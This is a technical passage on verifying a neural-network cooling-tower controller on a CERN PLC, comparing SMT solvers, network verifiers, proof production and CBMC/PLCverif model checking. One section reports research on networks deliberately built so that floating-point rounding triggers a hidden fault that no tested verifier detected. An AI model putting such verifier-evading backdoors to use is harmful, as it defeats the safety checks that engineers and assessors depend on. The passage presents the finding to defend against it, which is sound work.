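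Lopez-Miguel and colleagues state that the number types in Z3 differed from the PLC's, without naming them. Z3 offers 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the mismatch suggests real arithmetic. Their description doesn't show whether the temperatures could vary continuously or only in tenths. Anyone reusing the encoding should check the variable declarations in the Z3 notebook, which is part of the published code, *Verification of a neural network controller encoded on a PLC program*. A proof would depend on these details. They matter less for the existing results, because every property that Z3 could handle had a counterexample, which an engineer can replay on the controller.

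### Why Z3 slows down as the network grows

Z3 took about 8 to 47 minutes on average, depending on the kind of cooling-tower property, although the network has only 32 hidden ReLUs. Each extra ReLU adds a choice that can double the number of combinations. Duong and colleagues say this growth is why general solvers do not scale to large networks.

Conflict learning should keep the search well below that maximum, but it works poorly on a plain encoding. Suppose the solver has decided that the first ReLU in the two-neuron network is active but has not yet decided the second. The theory solver then has no condition on h2, so a violation still looks possible and the solver has to decide the second ReLU too. A network verifier would already have computed that h2 lies between 0 and 1, and a tighter bound would end the search there.

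More layers make this worse. The input to a neuron in the fourth layer depends on the outputs of 24 earlier ReLUs. Until the solver has set most of these to active or inactive, it can infer little about that neuron. It therefore finds many contradictions late. These involve many choices, so the rules it learns from them exclude few combinations.

Z3 also calculates with exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors in the solver itself. However, a trained weight with eight decimal places becomes a long fraction, and products of such fractions are even longer.

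Solving time depends on the input range as well as the number of neurons. Z3 can prove a property of a 64-neuron network in a second or two when the inputs vary only slightly, but fail to finish within an hour when they vary ten times as much. When Z3 runs out of time, it is worth trying the same SMT-LIB file in MathSAT or cvc5, two other general solvers that sometimes finish when Z3 does not.

### Turning the PLC loops into equations

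The PLC program computes each neuron by adding products to a variable called `temp` and then resetting it to zero. An SMT formula has no loops and no variables that change, so every new value of `temp` needs its own name or its own place in a longer expression. For the cooling-tower network, the formula contains 36 weighted sums with 248 multiplications.

Writing them out by hand would be slow and error-prone. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues unrolled the loops and used Z3's Python interface, where an ordinary Python loop can build the expressions:

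```
for i in range(8):
    total = bias[i]
    for j in range(8):
        total = total + weights[j][i] * previous[j]
    layer.append(If(total > 0, total, 0))
```

This code builds a formula for each of eight neurons, using `If` to create the two ReLU cases. It performs no numerical calculation on the inputs.

The script saves typing, but the engineer still has to write it, copy the weights out of the PLC program and check the result. A typical mistake is to write `weights[i][j]` instead of `weights[j][i]`. Between two layers of eight neurons the weight table is square, so Python would report no error, and Z3 would analyse a different network. Comparing the outputs of the formula and the PLC program on a few dozen inputs would expose this mistake. The engineer has to repeat the comparison whenever the PLC program changes, unless the script reads the weights directly from that program.

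### Solvers built for networks

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, one of the first SMT solvers designed for ReLU networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, to handle ReLUs directly. Reluplex first finds values that satisfy the linear conditions, ignoring the ReLUs. It then repairs the ReLUs whose inputs and outputs do not match, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs keep failing.

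For the query y > 0.9, Reluplex might first try x = 0, h1 = 0.95, h2 = 0 and y = 0.95. These values satisfy the linear conditions, but h1 should equal ReLU(0), which is 0. Raising x to 0.95 fixes the first ReLU, and the second is still correct because ReLU(−0.95) is 0, so Reluplex has found a counterexample without splitting.

Duong and colleagues point out that Reluplex and Planet, another solver of the same period, moved the ReLU choices out of the SAT solver and into the theory solver. This postponed many splits but lost much of the benefit of conflict learning.

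Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, kept the general approach and added better ways to avoid splits. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) describes its basic loop. A linear programming solver looks for values that satisfy the linear conditions. If there are none, that branch is finished. Otherwise, Marabou checks the values against the activation functions. If they satisfy those too, they are a counterexample. If not, Marabou splits the problem and repeats the loop on each part. Bound propagation fixes many ReLUs as active or inactive before the search reaches them, and the user can choose among several rules for selecting the next split. Marabou reads ONNX and VNN-LIB files, so the engineer does not have to write the equations.

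NeuralSAT returned the ReLU choices to the SAT solver. It has one true-or-false variable per ReLU, and its theory solver computes bounds that remain valid while some ReLUs are undecided. Duong and colleagues illustrate the search on a network with inputs a in [−1, 1] and b in [−2, 2]:

p = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.5b + 1), q = ReLU(a + b − 1), y = −p + q − 1.

The property is y ≤ 0, and NeuralSAT proves it as follows:

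1. With no ReLU decided, the upper bound is y ≤ 1, so a violation looks possible.
2. NeuralSAT assumes that the second ReLU is inactive. Then q = 0, and since p is never negative, y ≤ −1. The solver learns that the second ReLU must be active.
3. That means a + b > 1, which forces p to be at least 0.5. The first ReLU must therefore be active too, and the solver does not have to try the alternative. The bound is now y ≤ 0.5.
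4. With both ReLUs active, y = 1.5a + 0.5b − 3, which is at most −0.5. This contradicts y > 0, so the property holds.

Two contradictions rule out all four combinations. Step 2 rules out two of them at once because its bound holds whether the first ReLU is active or inactive. A plain Z3 encoding has no such bound.

NeuralSAT can also restart. It drops all its current choices, keeps the rules it has learned, and tries the ReLUs in a different order. Duong and colleagues report that conflict learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT solve 53 per cent more problems on one difficult benchmark. NeuralSAT also clearly outperformed Marabou, which had no conflict learning at the time.

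Lopez-Miguel and colleagues rated Z3 "medium" for both performance and scalability, but that rating doesn't extend to SMT-style methods as a class. NeuralSAT, which is one of them, finished fourth of 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026. It combines logical search with bounds computed by the same family of techniques that the winner, α,β-CROWN, uses. In their 2025 review, Fink and colleagues conclude that SMT and similar encodings fail on deep networks when used alone, and that the leading tools combine them with methods that propagate sets or bounds.

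NeuralSAT's developers say in the report by Ladner and colleagues that it needs no tuning, which is an advantage for an engineer. However, it requires a Gurobi licence, and its incorrect results in the competition are a reason to confirm any proof with a second tool.

General solvers remain useful for conditions that network verifiers do not accept. Z3 can combine the network's equations with whole-number counters, stored values and the logic of an interlock in one formula. On a small network, that flexibility may be worth a wait of several minutes.

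### Softmax and tanh

ReLU networks suit SMT solvers because ReLU is linear on each side of zero. Softmax and tanh contain exponentials, which Z3 does not support in such formulas, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues could not use it to check the softmax overflow property. MathSAT and cvc5 accept exponentials but seldom finish in a reasonable time, and even a few dozen neurons with a smooth activation function can be too many.

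The engineer can often restate the property in a way that removes the exponential in softmax. Softmax preserves the order of its inputs, so the mode with the highest score also has the largest output. Any property about the selected mode can therefore use the scores directly.

The overflow property also has a linear substitute. If the PLC program computes the exponentials directly in 32-bit arithmetic, two conditions are sufficient:

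- No score exceeds 80. The three exponentials and their sum then stay well within the representable range.
- At least one score is −80 or higher. Otherwise all three exponentials could round to zero, and the program would divide zero by zero.

Z3 can check both conditions on the scores, and the limit of 80 leaves room for small rounding errors.

A requirement on the size of a share is slightly harder to encode. Suppose ventilation's share must be at least 80 per cent. If its score exceeds each of the other two by at least ln 8, or about 2.08, its share is at least 1/(1 + 1/8 + 1/8), which is 80 per cent. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it would not prove that the share is too small.

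The engineer can replace the tanh curve in a hidden layer with straight lines above and below it. For example, when z lies between 0 and 1, tanh(z) lies between 0.76z and z. An `unsat` answer is still a proof, but a `sat` answer may be a false alarm, as with the triangle that encloses a ReLU.

Using more pieces makes false alarms less likely. With one piece from 0 to 1, the lines are up to 0.24 apart. With separate lines for each half of that range, the largest gap falls below 0.1. But each piece adds another case to the search, so a tighter approximation makes the formula harder to solve.

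Another option is to change the controller. If the PLC program itself computes a piecewise linear approximation of tanh, the encoding is exact and the solver can give a definite answer. The engineer then has to check that the approximation does not make the controller noticeably worse.

Some network verifiers construct such bounds automatically. Ladner and colleagues list tanh and sigmoid among the functions that α,β-CROWN supports, and sigmoid and softmax among those that PyRAT supports. For a network with many smooth activations, these tools are a better starting point than a general solver.

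### Proofs that another program can check

An `unsat` answer, unlike a counterexample, comes with no input that the engineer can run to confirm it. Proof production addresses this problem by making the solver record why each branch failed. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes the method for Marabou. The proof is a tree in which each split corresponds to a decision and each leaf contains a contradiction. In the two-neuron network, the leaf where only the first ReLU is active has these conditions:

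y − x = 0, x ≤ 1, y > 1.

Adding the first two conditions gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts the third. The solver stores the multiplier used for each condition in this sum, which is 1 for both. A separate checker repeats the addition, confirms the contradiction and moves to the next leaf. It must also confirm that the splits cover every case.

The checker can be much simpler than the solver because it does not search. It also needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. If a rounding error causes Marabou to return a false `unsat`, the check fails at the affected leaf and the user receives a warning.

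The main difficulty is proof size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. The proof for even a small network may therefore need a lot of memory. Better engineering can shorten many proofs, but no method can guarantee a short proof of every true property unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most specialists doubt.

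Many recorded facts are unnecessary because the solver derives bounds during the search that no final contradiction uses. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove these facts and then look for further dependencies that the proof doesn't need. Their best algorithm made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but verification itself took 7 to 20 per cent longer.

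The same group used proofs to improve the search. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) connects Marabou to CaDiCaL, an established SAT solver that can produce its own proofs, to add the conflict learning that Marabou lacked. When a branch fails, its proof shows which conditions led to the contradiction. The solver can then learn a rule that leaves out the other choices and so excludes more combinations.

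PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT proofs, so a checker from a different developer can verify them. Earlier tools used their own formats. PICID produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases and significantly outperformed other tools that produce comparable proofs. Only a handful of network verifiers produce proofs.

Producing proofs also limits how fast the tools can run. According to Isac's tutorial, Marabou cannot produce proofs in its parallel mode, which divides a query among several processor cores. This should be acceptable for a network the size of CERN's, whose three inputs and 32 ReLUs keep the number of splits fairly low. An engineer could store the proof with the safety case, and an assessor could check it without trusting the solver.

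The checker confirms only that the formula has no solution, so the assessor still needs separate evidence that the formula matches the PLC program.

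## Model checking the controller's own code

A model checker derives its formula from the PLC program, so nobody has to write the network out as equations. It also keeps the program's number types, so a proof takes rounding into account. However, run times are long, and the method can only handle small networks.

### PLCverif's five steps

Darvas, Blanco and Molnár, in *PLCverif Re-engineered*, describe the tool's workflow, which has five steps.

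**Parsing.** PLCverif reads the PLC program and turns it into a control-flow automaton. This is a graph whose locations are points in the program and whose transitions are the moves between them. A transition can have a guard, which is a condition for taking it, and actions, which are usually assignments to variables. For a layer of eight neurons that receives eight values, the automaton looks like this, with some small steps merged:

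| From | Guard | Actions | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of layer | none | i := 0 | Next neuron |
| Next neuron | i ≤ 7 | j := 0 | Next product |
| Next product | j ≤ 7 | temp := temp + previous[j] × weight[j, i]; j := j + 1 | Next product |
| Next product | j > 7 | output[i] := MAX(0, temp + bias[i]); temp := 0; i := i + 1 | Next neuron |
| Next neuron | i > 7 | none | Start of the following layer |

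A special call transition links this automaton to a separate one for the MAX function. An outer automaton represents the PLC cycle. It gives the inputs new values, calls the main program and returns to the start.

The engineer can state the requirement as an assertion in a code comment, as the CERN team did, or by filling in a sentence pattern. One pattern requires that whenever a condition α is true at the end of a PLC cycle, a condition β is also true at the end of that cycle. For the fan-speed constraint, α is "the mode is ventilation" and β is "the speed lies between 0.6 and 1". The pattern describes the desired behaviour directly, so the engineer doesn't have to remember to negate it.

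**Reducing the automaton.** PLCverif removes parts of the program that cannot affect the requirement. This can help a lot with ordinary control code, where one valve's logic may not depend on another's. It helps little with a fully connected network, because every hidden neuron can affect every output. If a property concerns only the mode, PLCverif could remove the eight multiplications that produce the fan speed, but it would still need the other 240.

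**Running the model checker.** PLCverif translates the reduced automaton into the input language of NuSMV, nuXmv, Theta or CBMC, then runs that tool. The CERN team used CBMC for the network. Early versions of PLCverif gave CBMC C code full of jump instructions, in which it could not recognise loops. Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez (2022), in *PLCverif*, report that the tool now writes ordinary structured loops.

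PLCverif gives the engineer a readable report with the result and any counterexample. It can also write the counterexample's values to a file for a simulator or a real PLC, so the engineer can check whether the fault occurs there.

This workflow can handle large conventional programs. Darvas and colleagues describe a magnet-test safety program with about 10,000 lines of code, 120 inputs and 80 outputs. PLCverif checked all 163 assertions in roughly four hours. The code for the cooling-tower network is far shorter, yet checking one of its properties could take more than an hour.

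### How CBMC turns the program into one formula

CBMC is a bounded model checker, so it examines runs only up to a chosen length. It treats each input as nondeterministic, able to take any value of its type within the limits the engineer sets. For the cooling tower, the first temperature is a 16-bit integer that the CERN team restricted to values from 200 to 250, representing 20.0 to 25.0 degrees.

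CBMC then unwinds the loops by writing out their bodies repeatedly, and gives every assignment a new variable name. If the PLC program adds up the two-neuron network's outputs in a loop, and its input arrives in tenths, the search for a violation of y ≤ 1 becomes:

```
-10 <= k <= 10
x     = k / 10
h1    = max(0, x)
h2    = max(0, -x)
temp1 = 0 + h1
temp2 = temp1 + h2
temp2 > 1
```

Any values that satisfy all seven lines at once describe a complete run that violates the property. No such values exist here, so the property holds for all 21 inputs. CBMC performs each calculation in the program's own number format, so x is the 32-bit number closest to k/10.

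Lopez-Miguel and colleagues unwound the network's loops nine times, although no loop has more than eight iterations. The ninth unwinding lets CBMC check the loop condition once more and find that the loop has ended. With a limit of eight, CBMC 5.10, the version they used, would discard every run before it reached the assertion, and would therefore report no violation whatever the network's output.

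The `--unwinding-assertions` option guards against this mistake by reporting any loop that needs more iterations than the limit allows. The command printed in the study does not include it. The limit of nine is enough for the network loops, but the option would help if somebody later added a ninth neuron to a layer. The option will always report the outer loop, because a PLC cycle repeats forever.

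The `--partial-loops` option instead lets a run continue after the limit as if the loop had finished. A neuron might then add up only some of its weighted inputs, and CBMC could report a violation that the real program cannot produce.

### When bounded unwinding is a proof

Unwinding gives a complete proof for one pass through the network because the number of iterations is fixed and the unwinding limit covers it. If the program stores nothing between cycles, one cycle of the outer loop is enough to prove a bound on the outputs, and two are enough to prove a property that compares two runs, such as monotonicity. An unnecessary second cycle doubles the number of multiplications from 248 to 496.

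The engineer has to check that the program stores nothing between cycles. The cooling-tower code resets `temp` to zero after every neuron. Without the last reset, a value left over from one cycle could change the result of the next, and a check of only the first cycle would miss the fault.

Timers and counters store values. Suppose the program around the network raises an alarm after 100 consecutive cycles in bypass mode. A two-cycle check never reaches the alarm, so it cannot find a fault there. Darvas and colleagues met this limit when checking a program for the ITER fusion reactor. CBMC found violations quickly but was poorly suited to proving that none remained.

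A method called k-induction can extend a proof to every future cycle. Dantas and colleagues describe its two parts:

1. Base case: no violation occurs in the first k cycles.
2. Inductive step: after any k consecutive cycles without a violation, the next cycle has none either.

The counter behind the bypass alarm starts at zero, increases by one in each bypass cycle until it reaches 100, and returns to zero in any other mode. Setting k = 1 is enough to prove that it never exceeds 100. The counter is at most 100 after the first cycle. If it is at most 100 before any later cycle, the program either leaves it at 100, adds one to a smaller value, or resets it, so it is still at most 100 afterwards.

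That proof did not use the network's weights. The counter stays within its limit whichever mode the network selects, so the model checker can replace the network with a block that returns arbitrary outputs. If a property holds with arbitrary outputs, it also holds with the real network. If it fails, the engineer has to find out whether the network can produce the outputs in the counterexample. Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez consider this kind of abstraction for large PLC programs in general.

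### Why floating-point arithmetic is expensive

CBMC normally passes its formula to a SAT solver, which works only with true-or-false variables. CBMC therefore represents a 32-bit number as 32 variables, and every calculation as a circuit of logical operations on single bits.

A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign, an 8-bit exponent and 24 significant bits, one of them implicit. Multiplying two such numbers by long multiplication takes 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products, which the circuit must then add up. It must also add the exponents, shift the result into standard form and round it. To add two numbers, the circuit must first align them with a shift whose size depends on their values.

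The network's weights are constants, so on average about half of the rows in each multiplication disappear. That leaves around 12 rows of 24 bits, or 288 one-bit additions per multiplication and about 71,000 across 248 multiplications. A standard encoding uses 14 logical conditions for each addition, so the multiplications alone produce about a million conditions. An encoding over the real numbers needs only 36 weighted sums and 32 choices between active and inactive ReLUs.

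Rounding also rules out some algebraic shortcuts. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the nearest representable number to 100,000,001 is 100,000,000. Subtracting first gives 1. A solver for real numbers can reorder and cancel terms, but a bit-precise solver has to follow the program's order of operations.

Depth makes the search harder. In the printed PLC code, a value in the cooling tower's output layer follows a chain of about 40 additions, each of which rounds its result. The solver may have to settle many bits in the early layers before it can rule out an output. The constraints it derives from a failed attempt also apply to individual bits, so they may reveal little about a range of temperatures.

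Fink and colleagues consider model checking unsuitable for deep networks or networks with many inputs, for the same two reasons: very large state spaces and computationally demanding floating-point operations. They rate it the least scalable of six methods, though it is one of the three that can handle feedback between the controller and the plant.

### Softmax overflow in the deployed program

PLCverif was the only one of the three proof tools in the CERN study that could check all six properties, including softmax overflow. Nnenum could not handle softmax, and Z3 could not handle the exponential in softmax.

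Suppose the three mode scores are 95, 20 and 10. The first mode's share should be almost 1, but its exponential overflows in 32-bit arithmetic. Its share becomes "not a number", and the other two shares become zero. The mode the PLC selects then depends on how the programmer wrote the comparison, because every greater-than test against "not a number" is false.

Exhaustive testing also covered this property, but in Python. Python's standard floating-point numbers have 64 bits, so their exponential overflows only for inputs above about 709. If the test used these numbers, it would have computed the correct shares for these scores and missed the fault on the PLC.

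PLCverif found no violation in 11 seconds, far less than for the other properties, but the printed assertion cannot detect "not a number". The result also depends on how the C program represented the exponential, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do not describe. If CBMC treated the exponential as an arbitrary positive number, a negative share would be impossible, and the result would provide no information about the network's scores. Anyone repeating the check should look at that function in the published C code.

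### How software verifiers perform on network code

The CERN study covers one network and one software verifier. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) provides much broader evidence. Its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 C programs, each with a property that the researchers separately established to be true (450 programs) or false (462). The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. For the smallest programs, the researchers checked the property by trying every possible 32-bit input. They constructed other programs so that the answer was known in advance.

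They ran eight software verifiers on every program, with 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory for each attempt. On average, a verifier gave a correct answer for 11 per cent of the programs and an incorrect one for 3 per cent.

| Verifier | Correct proofs | Correct violations | False proofs | False violations | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
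| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

CBMC solved the most programs by a wide margin, but a quarter of its answers were wrong. All the wrong answers were false violations, which an engineer can catch by running the program on the reported input. None of its 66 proofs was false, although they cover only 15 per cent of the true properties.

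Many of the false violations arose because CBMC often let mathematical functions, such as the exponential, return any number, or any number within a rough range. But CBMC also reported 24 false violations for ReLU networks that encode logical formulas and call no such functions. When the researchers ran those programs on the reported inputs, the outputs satisfied the property.

The results by category show how quickly the tools fail as programs grow:

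| Category | Programs | CBMC correct | CBMC incorrect | ESBMC correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 69 | 7 | 72 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 23 | 33 | 27 |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 22 | 33 | 25 |
| Networks with a bounded slope | 108 | 55 | 0 | 16 |
| ReLU networks encoding logical formulas | 96 | 41 | 24 | 16 |
| Networks approximating a polynomial | 96 | 45 | 0 | 6 |
| Hopfield networks (error correction) | 80 | 36 | 24 | 0 |
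| Controllers trained by reinforcement learning | 296 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Networks estimating probability densities | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ESBMC gave no incorrect answers, but it usually reached its limit at very small networks. Among networks with a bounded slope, it proved true properties only when the layers were four neurons wide, which is about 70 parameters by Manino and colleagues' formula. It also solved every logical-formula network with five inputs. The largest of these has 322 parameters, but they all have only one hidden layer and very simple weights. CERN's network has 284 parameters, four hidden layers and trained weights, so it is probably near or beyond ESBMC's limit.

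The reinforcement-learning controllers are the closest to industrial use. Their tasks include balancing a pole on a cart and docking a spacecraft, and their two hidden layers have 64 to 256 neurons each. CBMC was the only verifier that solved any of these programs. The programs come from the competition for network verifiers, and Manino and colleagues had to rely on the network verifiers' answers for the true properties.

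The researchers also added C code for the mathematical functions, so that the verifiers would not have to assume what the functions return. The number of programs CBMC solved hardly changed, going from 371 to 354 with one library and to 375 with another, but its incorrect answers fell from 121 to 25 with the first library and to 69 with the second. ESBMC solved slightly fewer programs with either library, probably because it had more code to analyse. For a PLC program with a softmax, supplying code for the exponential is therefore worth the effort with CBMC, provided that the code behaves like the PLC's own function.

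To measure progress, Manino and colleagues ran nine yearly versions of ESBMC, which they help to develop, on the same 912 programs:

| Version | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 83 |
| 2019 | 170 | 123 |
| 2020 | 166 | 123 |
| 2021 | 211 | 115 |
| 2022 | 421 | 315 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

A bug in ESBMC's k-induction caused the jump in 2022 by making the tool report proofs for 234 false properties. The developers found the bug only after they had released the first version of NeuroCodeBench. ESBMC has since become much more reliable, but the 2026 version solves about as many programs as the 2018 version. The benchmark also prompted other developers to correct their tools before the 2024 software verification competition. Its second version has had a smaller effect so far.

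### Fixed-point and quantised networks

Model checking is better suited to networks that use short integers than to those that use floating-point numbers. Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, often in fixed-point format, where every number is a whole multiple of a small fixed step. Multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 64 one-bit products, compared with 576 for two 32-bit floating-point numbers. Adding integers also doesn't require lining up exponents first.

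Quantisation can change whether a property holds. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, use this network as an example:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4·x2).

The output must be at least 2.7. For x1 = 0.749 and x2 = 0.498, exact arithmetic gives 2.745, which is acceptable. With six binary digits after the point, every number is a multiple of 1/64. Truncating the inputs gives 47/64 and 31/64, and the output becomes 172/64, or about 2.69, which violates the requirement. Rounding to the nearest multiple gives 48/64 and 32/64, and an output of 2.75. A tool must model the rounding rule as well as the format, because the same number of bits can give either result.

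Sena and colleagues checked the network's C code with a model checker, after preparing the code to make the search easier. They calculated a range for each variable and added it as an assumption, removed code that did not affect the property, and replaced curved activation functions with lookup tables. Their method handled networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour, in both fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic. These results look better than those on NeuroCodeBench, but the test cases were different, and general software verifiers do not prepare neural network code this way.

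In theory, verifying a quantised network is harder than verifying one over the real numbers, because the solver cannot treat the calculations as linear. In a 2024 study by Matos and colleagues on choosing a safe level of quantisation, cited by Manino and colleagues, software verifiers also ran out of time more often than network verifiers. Other researchers use mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists QEBVerif and Aster as tools that use it on quantised networks.

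An integer network could be a reasonable choice for a PLC if the engineer plans to rely on model checking. The cooling tower's temperatures already arrive as integers, in tenths of a degree. The engineer would have to confirm that the quantised network still follows the predictive controller closely enough and that no sum overflows the integer type. A model checker can check for overflow in the code itself.

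### What PLC tools have added since 2023

In 2025, CERN was still planning to extend its verification work to control systems that include neural networks, according to the roadmap in Fernández Adiego's talk abstract, *Application of formal methods to critical control systems at CERN* (2025).

Dantas and colleagues present ESBMC-PLC+ as a successor to PLCverif. It accepts programs in Structured Text, the standard language on which Siemens based SCL. An open-source compiler, MATIEC, translates the program to C, and ESBMC then tries to prove the program's properties by k-induction. This route supports arrays and floating-point numbers, so it could in principle accept a neural network. But none of the 18 programs in the evaluation contains one, and the results on NeuroCodeBench suggest that ESBMC would struggle with the arithmetic.

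The tool looks more useful for the timers and counters around a network. On programs with integer timers, it was 400 to 2,000 times faster than the method PLCverif uses for unbounded proofs. It can handle all 65,536 values of a 16-bit timer in one query instead of enumerating them.

A model checker can quickly report a violation that comes from a badly written requirement, as in the only Structured Text example from Dantas and colleagues. The program starts motor A, waits for a timer, then stops A and starts motor B. They require that A and B never run together and that B never runs while A is off. ESBMC found a violation of the second requirement in 118 milliseconds, which they describe as a real safety defect. But the two requirements together forbid motor B from ever running, so the fault is in the specification.

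## Moving between PLC code and verification tools

PLCverif works on the PLC program itself. The other tools need a translated copy of the network, and a result about the copy applies to the PLC only if the translation preserves the property and the two versions' outputs are close enough.

### What CERN changed to use nnenum

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues copied the weights by hand from the PLC code into a .nnet file (a plain-text format for ReLU networks), then converted it to ONNX. Because nnenum didn't support softmax or a second output, they removed the softmax and split the network into one part for the mode and one for the fan speed.

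| Step | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights into .nnet, then ONNX | Every property of the network, if all the numbers arrive unchanged | The PLC's number types and the code around the network |
| Removing the softmax | The winning mode, and with it mode reachability, monotonicity and robustness | Softmax overflow and limits on the size of a share |
| Splitting the network | Properties of the mode alone or the speed alone | Any property that links the two, such as the fan-speed constraint |

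Copying a network between PLC code and a verification tool can change it without causing an error message. A 32-bit floating-point number can need nine significant decimal digits to be recovered exactly, so a text file with fewer digits may define slightly different weights.

Input scaling is a bigger risk. A .nnet file stores a mean and a range for each input, and the user subtracts the mean and divides by the range before running the network. By default, the .nnet-to-ONNX converter in the Python package pycasx does not build this scaling into the weights. With a mean of 22.5 degrees and a range of 5, temperatures from 20 to 25 degrees become inputs from −0.5 to 0.5. If the engineer writes the property for inputs from 20 to 25, the tool checks temperatures from 122.5 to 147.5 degrees. Setting every mean to 0 and every range to 1 avoids the problem if the PLC program does no scaling of its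 own.

Removing the softmax is guaranteed to preserve the winning mode only in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax can turn a very small difference between two scores into a tie. For example, the exponentials of 0.10000000 and 0.10000001 round to the same number, so the two modes get equal softmax outputs and the selected mode depends on the order of the comparisons in the PLC code. A proof about the scores therefore doesn't establish which mode the PLC selects when two scores are nearly equal.

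The split was avoidable, because a single output array could have held the mode scores and the speed together.

Neither VeriNet nor α,β-CROWN worked for CERN's team, so they had no second verifier to check the translated network. Engineers now have more verifiers to choose from. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and PyRAT took part in every benchmark of the 2026 competition. PyRAT also supports softmax, so an engineer who repeats the CERN study today may need only the first of the three steps.

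### Why a proof over real numbers can fail on the PLC

Even a perfect copy of the weights leaves a difference in arithmetic. SoftSign, an activation function that some networks use because it is cheaper to compute than a sigmoid, shows the effect in a single line of code:

s(x) = x / (1 + |x|).

Over the real numbers, s never decreases as x increases. Manino and colleagues give two inputs for which the 32-bit version does decrease:

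| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| x | 15 | 15.00000286 |
| Denominator, exact | 16 | 16.00000286 |
| Denominator, 32-bit | 16 | 16.00000381 |
| s(x), exact | 0.9375 | 0.93750001 |
| s(x), 32-bit | 0.9375 | 0.93749994 |

The second denominator lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rounding rule selects the upper one, which makes the quotient slightly too small. The drop of 6 × 10^-8 would make no difference to a fan, but it means the program is not monotonic, even if monotonicity has been proved over the real numbers.

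Someone who controls the weights can turn such tiny errors into large ones. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish a verifier that is sound for exact arithmetic from one that is sound for the network as it actually runs. Their simplest attack uses a neuron that computes

2^24 + 1 − 2^24.

The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because rounding removes the added 1. The researchers used this neuron to switch on a hidden fault in a classifier of handwritten digits. One version of the network classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected the fault when it depended on a precision other than the verifier's own.

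The order of additions can also act as a trigger. A program that adds 512 ones and then adds and subtracts a very large number gets 512, but if it starts with the large number, it gets 0 because each 1 is lost in rounding. None of the eight verifiers found a fault that depended on this difference, although none of the computing environments in the study triggered it either. All eight verifiers found an easier version, whose effect on a graphics processor depended on the batch size. With one software library, the network scored 0.11 per cent when given one image at a time and 98.11 per cent when given ten.

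These networks were built to deceive, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like them. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the risk for normally trained image classifiers. The method Murray tested bounds how fast a network's outputs can change and uses that bound to certify that small changes to an image cannot alter its class. Murray found false guarantees only for changes between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6. A search through the test images found none at the usual size of change.

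Murray then added a million to every neuron in one network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, but the search now found counterexamples to the guarantees for 24 test images. Rounding errors grow with the intermediate values, even when those values later cancel. An engineer should therefore check the size of the values inside a network as well as its outputs.

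A PLC is easier to verify than a graphics processor because the printed program performs its additions one after another in a fixed order. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound for such a program if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rule. But an ONNX file does not specify the order of additions, so an engineer whose verifier reads only this file needs a margin that covers every possible order.

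### Adding a safety margin

Rounding to the nearest 32-bit number causes a relative error of at most u = 2^-24, or about 6 × 10^-8. In the second, third and fourth hidden layers of the cooling-tower network, each neuron adds nine terms: eight products and a bias. The PLC rounds the first product once when it multiplies, and up to eight more times as it adds the other terms. The standard error model that Murray uses gives

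|error| ≤ ((1 + u)^9 − 1) · S ≈ 5.4 × 10^-7 · S,

where S is the sum of the absolute values of the nine terms. If S is 100, the error in that neuron is at most about 5 × 10^-5. Terms of 50 and −49.9 contribute 99.9 to S, although they add up to only 0.1. The bound holds for any order of addition, provided that no number overflows and that the PLC rounds every operation in the standard way. Numbers very close to zero add a further error that is negligible here.

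The next layer multiplies this error by its weights and adds its own rounding error. Let δ_i be the largest error in any neuron of layer i, and A_i the largest sum of absolute weights going into one neuron. Then, apart from a negligible product of two small errors,

δ_i ≤ A_i · δ_(i−1) + 5.4 × 10^-7 · S_i.

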